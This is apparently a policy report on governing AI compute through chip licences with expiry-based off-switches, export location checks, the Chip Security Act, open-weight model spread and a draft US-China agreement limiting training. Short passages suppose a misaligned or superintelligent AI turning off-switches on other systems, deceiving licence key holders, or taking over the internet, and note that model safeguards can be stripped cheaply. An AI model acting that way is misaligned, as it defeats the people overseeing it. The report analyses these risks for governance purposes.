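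*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), written for the British research agency ARIA, proposes a broader system called flexHEG. It places the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, "guarantee" processor. All data and instructions pass through the second processor, which can record what the chip does and block what the rules forbid. A flexHEG could require a licence for all work or only for certain work, such as very large training runs. When a licence expired, the chip could fall back to basic rules, such as working only in small clusters. A hospital could then keep running a modest model while its cloud provider was in dispute with the regulator.

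### Why the permission expires

A chip's owner controls what information reaches it and could block a remote "stop" command. Petrie and colleagues therefore call an expiring licence the only reliable kind of remote off-switch. An owner who disconnects the chip also cuts it off from renewals, so it stops working when its licence expires. This applies to smuggled chips too, even if the authority does not know where they are.

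However, a broken cable that blocks renewal has the same effect as a refusal by the authority. Shorter licences let the authority stop a chip sooner but make accidental stoppages more likely. Suppose the 20,000-chip cluster from the earlier example renews its licences halfway through each term, and each renewal restores the full term.

| Full term | How long the cluster runs after a refusal | Most operations it can still perform | Licensing outage it can always survive |
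|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 15 to 30 days | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 15 days |
| 7 days | 3.5 to 7 days | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 3.5 days |
| 1 day | 12 to 24 hours | 6.9 × 10²³ | 12 hours |
| 1 hour | 30 to 60 minutes | 2.9 × 10²² | 30 minutes |

With 30-day licences, the cluster could perform twice the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations after the authority had refused to renew. Hourly licences would nearly remove that problem. But if the licensing service then failed for two days, the cluster would be idle for at least 47 hours, which would cost about $1.9 million if each chip rents for $2 an hour. Every other cluster using the same service would stop too. Petrie suggests terms of several days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices to deliver licences in an emergency. A week looks like a reasonable compromise for most data centres.

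Two details of Petrie's design affect these figures. The allowance counts operations, not hours, so an owner who runs the chips at half speed can make a 30-day licence last 60 days. A chip also loses its remaining allowance when its power is cut. This is useful against thieves, who have to unplug a chip to move it, but a data centre would need new licences immediately after a blackout.

Chip licences would be too slow for an emergency like the Hugging Face attack, in which the agents' access ended within about two days. The operator would still need the faster stops described earlier. Licences are better suited to stolen chips and to a company that keeps training for weeks after an authority tells it to stop.

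### What exists and what needs new chips

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. The table covers those most relevant to shutdown and licensing.

| Function | Readiness | New chips needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers cut off customers; inspectors visit data centres | Usable now | No |
| Location checks by signal delay | Near-term, and Nvidia already runs a version | No, except for strong protection against tampering |
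| Licences that build on existing security features | Near-term for commercial use; resisting expert attackers needs research | Not for a basic version |
| Trustworthy counts of operations on the chip | Needs research | Yes; current counters exist for debugging, and firmware can reach them |
| Embedded off-switches | Needs research | Yes |
| FlexHEGs | Needs research | New enclosures and processors, though early versions might adapt existing servers |
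| Joint cryptographic approval of training runs by several parties | Speculative | Depends on the design |

Nobody has manufactured Petrie's security blocks or a flexHEG, or tested either against physical attack. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that wide deployment would take another four years. If work began in January 2027, the controls would become widespread sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari thinks the concentration of chipmaking, on which these controls depend, could erode by about 2032 on a pessimistic view or 2036 on an optimistic one.

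Old chips without an off-switch would provide a shrinking share of total computing power, even if they all stayed in use. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had an off-switch, the old chips would provide half of the total after ten months and less than 4 per cent after four years. But any 20,000 of them could still train the model in the earlier example, so a licensing law would also have to cover large clusters of old chips, perhaps by registering them.

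Ansari advises governments to fund the research before requiring the technology, because a law that requires something nobody has built is unenforceable and makes the regulator look foolish. This is sound advice for embedded off-switches, but a weaker reason to delay location checks, which companies can already run.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to keep advanced chips from reaching China illegally. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, the original Senate bill would have required location checks on exported chips within 180 days. Exporters would also have had to report tampering or diversion to the Commerce Department.

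Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes that version, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. The security mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as "periodic on-site audits". Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, objects that owners can move smuggled chips before an audit they expect. This is a good objection, but the department could meet it by requiring surprise audits.

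Location checks rely on the speed of light. If a chip answers a trusted server in Singapore within two milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 600 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 300 kilometres. An owner can make the chip look farther away by delaying the answer, but can't make the signal travel faster. The check fails if the owner extracts the chip's secret identity key, because an ordinary computer in Singapore could then answer for a chip in China.

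In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review.

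On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require newer cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The system covers more than 100,000 processors and estimates their location partly from signal delay (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). This largely answers the claim that tracking is infeasible, but it does not show how well the software resists an owner who tries to cheat.

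The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on 8 December. A day later, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that the House's final version included the Chip Security Act and that Congress was on track to pass it within days. The package also contains the Match Act, another export-control bill, and the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. In 2025, Nvidia got a similar measure removed from the defence bill with White House support. This time, lawmakers acted just after questioning its chief executive, Jensen Huang, about whether he had knowingly helped chips reach China.

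The committee's version of the Chip Security Act would require proof of where exported chips are. It would not create an operating licence for chips or require a way to turn them off, and because it covers exported chips, it would not affect a developer training a model in Texas. It could still make licences easier to introduce later, because a chip that can prove its identity to a distant server already has some of the technology that a licence needs.

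### Tampering and stolen keys

Hardware controls are harder to protect than a password on a distant server because a chip's owner can attack it for months in private. Petrie's design therefore repeats the control in thousands of blocks on each chip. An attacker would have to disable most of these blocks without damaging the logic beside them, and then do the same to the next chip. The design is meant to stop a secret project with about $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 chips or more.

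Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 per cent of an Nvidia H100. Ansari doubts that blocks so small leave room for protection against attackers who manipulate the voltage or measure power use. Even if that protection tripled the size of each block, the blocks would take up only about 1.5 per cent of the chip.

A government laboratory could probably defeat the blocks on one chip by editing its circuits with an ion beam. Ansari considers this impractical for thousands of chips and worries more that a state could insert a flaw at the factory, which would affect a whole production run. Petrie proposes that inspectors take apart a sample of finished chips to look for such flaws. Ansari aims to make cheating cost companies more than complying, and to make a state that cheats leave evidence, rather than to make the blocks unbreakable.

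The authority's signing key is a more attractive target than any chip. A thief who copied it could issue unlimited licences, and nobody could replace the matching public key on chips already sold, because it is part of the circuit. An attacker who destroyed every copy of the signing key would permanently disable the chips. Petrie proposes separate keys for different batches of chips, backups in several places, and a rule that several independent parties must sign. If any three of five parties can issue a licence, an attacker has to compromise three of them to issue false licences, or eliminate three to prevent new ones. These precautions would help a great deal, but a single software flaw could still affect all five parties.

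A related unsolved problem, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), is how to stop hackers or a misaligned AI from using an off-switch against other AI systems. A superintelligent system might also obtain licences for itself. If it could deceive the people who hold the keys, it would not need to break the cryptography, because the chip checks only whether the signature is genuine.

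### Would buyers trust the chips?

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that compulsory location features would give attackers a new way into systems that depend on the chips. The concern has a precedent in the Clipper chip, which the US government promoted in 1993. The chip encrypted telephone calls but let officials obtain the keys. A researcher found a way around the government's access the following year, few people bought the devices, and the government gave up the plan.

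Foreign buyers also have reason to distrust chips that can be shut down remotely. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, including tracking and remote shutdown. Nvidia denied that its chips contained kill switches. Ansari expects importing countries to resist controls that let a few chip-producing states disable importers' computers, and cites a model in which very strict export rules lead a rival to develop its own chips faster.

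The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, replies that location checks would allow more exports, because officials could approve sales they would otherwise block for fear of smuggling. This argument is persuasive for location checks, which mainly give the seller's government information, but much less so for licences, which would let that government shut down another country's data centres. Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the whole flexHEG design so that each side could inspect it, and letting a group of states control the rules together. This would take years to negotiate, and using chips to verify a treaty raises other problems.

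### Government overreach

Chip licences would give officials more power than they had over Anthropic in June 2026, when the government needed the company to withdraw its models and Anthropic could argue before it complied. If the chips had required licences, officials could have let the licences expire, and the chips would have stopped working.

Petrie and colleagues accept that a worldwide system of this kind would have "significant potential for abuse". They suggest requiring several governments' approval, permanently allowing some harmless uses, or having the chips report what they do without blocking anything. The last option would remove the power to shut chips down, but regulators could still use the reports to check how much training compute a developer says it used.

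These safeguards do not settle who may refuse a licence and why. Perez argues that stopping is a legal practice as well as a technical one. That is especially relevant here because a chip cannot check whether an official had a good reason for a refusal. A statute should treat a refusal to renew as a shutdown order, with the same requirements for evidence, published reasons and quick review. Otherwise an official could shut down a company by leaving its application unanswered.

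### Running a model takes far fewer chips

Controls on chips work best against large training runs. The two-terabyte model in the earlier example took 20,000 chips to train, but 25 H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, can hold it. If an engineer compresses the weights to a quarter of their size, seven are enough. Someone who stole the weights could therefore run the model on a few old chips with no off-switch. Better training methods also keep reducing the hardware needed for a given capability, and developers have already trained models of up to ten billion weights on computers spread across continents.

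Petrie and colleagues concede that flexHEGs could govern only frontier AI, but they offer a partial solution for inference. The chips that train a model could encrypt its weights so that only other approved chips can decrypt them. Stolen weights would then be useless, and the developer could run the model only with its required safeguards in place. Petrie suggests that future licences might likewise permit only particular models.

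This would be a more important control than the off-switch, because it would limit where a model can run after training. But it has to be in place before training begins, and it would not restrict weights that are already public. The guarantee processor also cannot detect how people use a model's answers, such as whether they repair a security flaw or exploit it.

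## Can the rules reach other countries and freely downloadable models?

A law works only if a government can find the people it binds and make them comply. That is very hard when someone has already downloaded an open-weight model, or when a developer is in another country. Both problems often arise at once, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

### How soon do open-weight models catch up?

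The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far such models trail closed models. It counts the days between a publicly available closed model first reaching a given score on an index of benchmarks and the release of the weights of an open model that matches it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on release. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model appearing. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

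Other measures show a longer delay between closed and open models. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that it has averaged four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't obtain in advance. Developers of closed models also have stronger models that they haven't released, so their real lead is probably longer than Raschka's figures suggest.

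Even so, a rule that binds only closed models will keep a dangerous ability from the public for only months. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) gives an example in a November report with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. In September an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete software exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model held back from general release five months earlier. Anyone can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The committees also describe break-ins at several large South Korean banks in the autumn, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

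The months of delay are still worth having if defenders use them. A software company with early access to a closed model can look for flaws and fix them before attackers get a freely downloadable model of similar ability.

### What can a law still do about open weights?

A law can do the most before a model is released, while the developer still has the only copy. It could require the developer to test the model with its safeguards removed, since that is the version attackers will use. It could also require a period in which customers use the model only through the developer's servers, so the developer can withdraw it if something goes wrong. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro this way for 12 days before it published the weights. A legal minimum would have to be far longer than that to reveal much.

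Moonshot also removed dangerous training material. It took security-related data out of the general training text and security tasks out of the later phase that rewards good performance, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). It then tested whether the model could exploit recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. A version trained with the material solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81 per cent. The previous model, K3, had solved 33.3 per cent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The removal therefore cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since K3.

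The effect was small because much of a model's hacking ability comes from learning to program. Removal may work better for knowledge that is easier to separate from ordinary skills, such as how to make a particular pathogen more infectious.

Moonshot says it doesn't want open weights to extend the limits of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. A legislature could turn this principle into a ban on publishing weights until closed models with the same dangerous abilities have been on the market for a fixed time. Outsiders would need to be able to repeat the comparison, which they can't do with Moonshot's internal benchmark. The rule would still fail for superintelligence, because it would let anyone publish a superintelligent model a few months after the first closed one went on sale.

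After a model is released, the law has to work through intermediaries. A hosting site such as Hugging Face could be required to check that a developer had filed its test results, and to take down models that failed the tests. This would stop casual users but not determined ones. When someone leaked Meta's first LLaMA model through a file-sharing network in 2023, Meta's takedown requests did not get rid of the copies. The House Homeland Security Committee points out that people can also adapt a downloaded model, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing its origin.

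Cloud providers are a better place to intervene, at least for the largest models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 2.8 trillion weights. Even compressed to a quarter of their usual size, they need at least 18 H100 chips, which most people would have to rent. At $2 an hour per chip, that costs only $36 an hour, which won't deter a criminal. But the provider could identify the customer and cut off the service. This control will weaken as smaller models gain the same abilities, and it doesn't bind providers in countries without the rule.

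The House report focuses instead on American companies' dependence on Chinese models. Its 12 recommendations include barring those models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). The report also recommends an "AI bill of materials" and an American open-weight initiative. The bill of materials would list the models inside each product, which would help a company find and replace a dangerous one. The initiative could reduce dependence on China, but it would also increase the number of capable models that nobody can recall.

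### Would a national rule move development abroad?

A developer that cannot get a licence in one country could train its model in another and sell access over the internet. But a frontier project is hard to move because it needs many chips, a lot of electricity and scarce staff. The company is more likely to stay where it is while a foreign competitor catches up. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Raschka's figures suggest that it might now take less time.

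Catching up is easier than overtaking, however. Kelley (2026) reports in *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* that American intelligence and security agencies warned in September 2026 of large-scale Chinese "distillation" of American models, which means training a model on another model's answers. A developer that relies on distillation would run out of better answers to copy if the leading developers stopped, so an American pause would probably slow some Chinese developers too, though nobody knows by how much.

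Governments have some influence over foreign developers because they control access to their own markets. The EU AI Act applies to models on the European market wherever the developer trained them, so a company that wants European customers has to comply. But a company can also choose not to release a model there. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its next image-capable Llama models in the European Union, citing uncertainty about the rules. Governments have even less influence of this kind over a foreign government laboratory or a model that a company uses only internally.

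Export controls work earlier, by limiting the chips a foreign developer can buy. Some restricted chips still get through, though it is hard to tell how many. Constantin reports that the White House accused Moonshot in July of using banned Nvidia chips, and a congressional investigation alleges that China obtains chip technology through sophisticated smuggling networks (*US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling and industrial* (2026)). Even effective controls only slow a rival down. They give it no reason to use the chips it has carefully, and may make it less willing to let American inspectors into its data centres.

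### A draft agreement between rivals

The draft by Scher and colleagues at MIRI would replace this contest with an agreement led by the United States and China. The two countries would form an executive council, which could later admit others, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and checks. Countries that joined could receive security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure, while those that refused might face sanctions.

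The agreement would set two limits on training compute. The table shows how long the chip from the earlier examples would take to reach each limit at a sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

| Training compute | Rule | Time on 16 chips | Time on 20,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Up to 18 days | Up to 21 minutes |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring | 18 days to 5 years | 21 minutes to 35 hours |
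| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited | More than 5 years | More than 35 hours |

The upper limit is a tenth of the European Union's threshold and below the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from January 2025. People could keep using existing models but could not train new ones on that scale. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous.

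To enforce the limits, the coalition would have to know where the chips are. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Governments would find existing chips through sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, intelligence work, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. They would track new chips from the factory. Inspectors would first establish whether a cluster was running existing models or training new ones, which would initially require ongoing physical access. Controls built into chips might later reduce the number of visits.

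Most unusually, the draft would require members to ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify, with exceptions for specialised uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, so governments could interview them and encourage their colleagues to report violations. Inspectors of permitted training runs would also check that developers used only approved methods, since a new method would suggest that someone had done banned research.

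If a country broke the rules, the others would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions. They could then use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" its work, a phrase broad enough to cover sabotage and perhaps military force. The restrictions might last for decades. Members would lift them only after researchers had succeeded for years at getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, and had agreed on methods that would work for superintelligence.

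### Could the agreement hold?

Better training methods would undermine a limit on compute, so the draft restricts research. The table shows how the pace of improvement changes the result for a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today. Scher and colleagues use a historical rate of threefold a year, while the newer estimate discussed earlier is about sixfold.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until the training fits under 10²⁴ FLOP | Time until 16 unmonitored chips could do it in a year |
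|---|---|---|
| 6 times | 2.6 years | 3.5 years |
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 5.6 years |
| 1.5 times | 11 years | 15 years |
| 1.2 times | 25 years | 34 years |

Without the research ban, the agreement would therefore fail within a few years. With a ban that slowed progress to a factor of 1.2 a year, it could last a generation. No experience shows whether a ban could slow progress that much. The draft's precedents are nuclear and chemical weapons research, which usually needs rare materials and special buildings. In contrast, someone can test an idea about training AI on a small computer. Scher and colleagues also note that progress can come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

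AI systems that do research are a further problem. Scher and colleagues say that once a model can automate much of AI development, governments would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them, which would be more intrusive. In September 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building its next generation. The draft's claim that it would suffice "if implemented today" dates from 2025 and is harder to defend now. Any capable research model whose weights become public before an agreement takes effect will remain available afterwards.

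A hidden cluster could be fairly small. About 7,900 of the example chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in a year. If each uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, the site needs about 11 megawatts, as much as a medium-sized factory might use. Electricity records alone would probably not reveal the site. Scher and colleagues answer that governments would combine many sources of information and that a secret project has to keep all its staff silent. But governments would also have to find older chips, including those already smuggled past export controls.

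Mutual distrust need not prevent an agreement. The draft assumes that each side will suspect the other of cheating, and lets both countries verify compliance independently. The United States and the Soviet Union did this under a 1987 treaty, destroying nearly 2,700 missiles while inspectors from each country watched the other. But inspectors with access to AI chips might learn military or commercial secrets, whereas counting missiles reveals little about how to build better ones. Scher and colleagues accept this risk, along with the loss of the American lead. They also argue that their agreement threatens freedom less than the present course, in which perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. That argument will persuade only people who think superintelligence is likely to come soon.

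Advanced chips are easier to track from the start than uranium, because very few factories make them, whereas many countries mine uranium. But inspections can miss undeclared work, as they did in Iraq before 1991, when inspectors regularly visited the declared nuclear sites while a secret enrichment programme ran elsewhere. The draft's short-notice inspections are a response to that kind of failure.

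A country might also break the agreement openly. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for one bomb, but a government that seized 100,000 monitored chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving the chips in existence shortens this time, and that dismantling them and the factories could extend it to a decade or more. They prefer to keep existing AI available and rely on verification and a firm response. A month is little time to agree on a response, though a run of that size would not necessarily produce superintelligence, especially if research had stopped.

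### Where companies and governments stand

Many people inside the industry want governments to prepare for a slowdown. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind's Shane Legg, according to Perez. One signatory said that pacing works only if it is international, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

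In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing embedded evaluators, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. He feared that within six to twelve months a group of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face attack, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. He argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. Parekh (2026) reported in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that Nvidia's Jensen Huang had dissented two days earlier. Parekh summed up the governments' reaction as "Washington and Beijing pass".

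On 30 November, Amodei announced in a second essay that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. After training each model that advances the frontier, the company will also wait 14 days before using it for research to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

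Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives estimates of the delays' effects from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, much less than its own length, because Anthropic's other research would continue. Lifland thinks the model behind this estimate slightly underestimates the effect. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait as AI took over more of the research, the wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A legal wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone it by about two months.

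Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, reach similar conclusions about superintelligence. They estimate that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days, because researchers can keep working with a slightly older model while they wait. They use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their result is not independent confirmation. The exact figures deserve little trust, but the reason for the small effect is convincing. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic's promise to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market flotation, and that the industry cannot be relied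 on to restrain itself.

President Trump has shown little interest in binding limits. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). That opposition would extend to an agreement banning training above 10²⁴ FLOP.

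China has supported international cooperation on AI without accepting limits of this kind. It signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023 and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, but neither restricts training. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that China's government has directed efforts to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The committee also says Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If those restrictions kept the models' weights private, they would do more to slow the spread of powerful open-weight models than any of the American proposals.

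Lifland and Amodei disagree about how much time is needed. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead, and wants the United States to pause its research and negotiate with China. If talks failed, he would have it resume as slowly as it could without falling behind. Amodei hopes a year or two would help greatly. But by Raschka's measure, the best Chinese open-weight model is only about three months behind the best American models on sale. Unless the unreleased American models are much further ahead, even Amodei's year or two would require China's cooperation or far more effective controls on chips and distillation.
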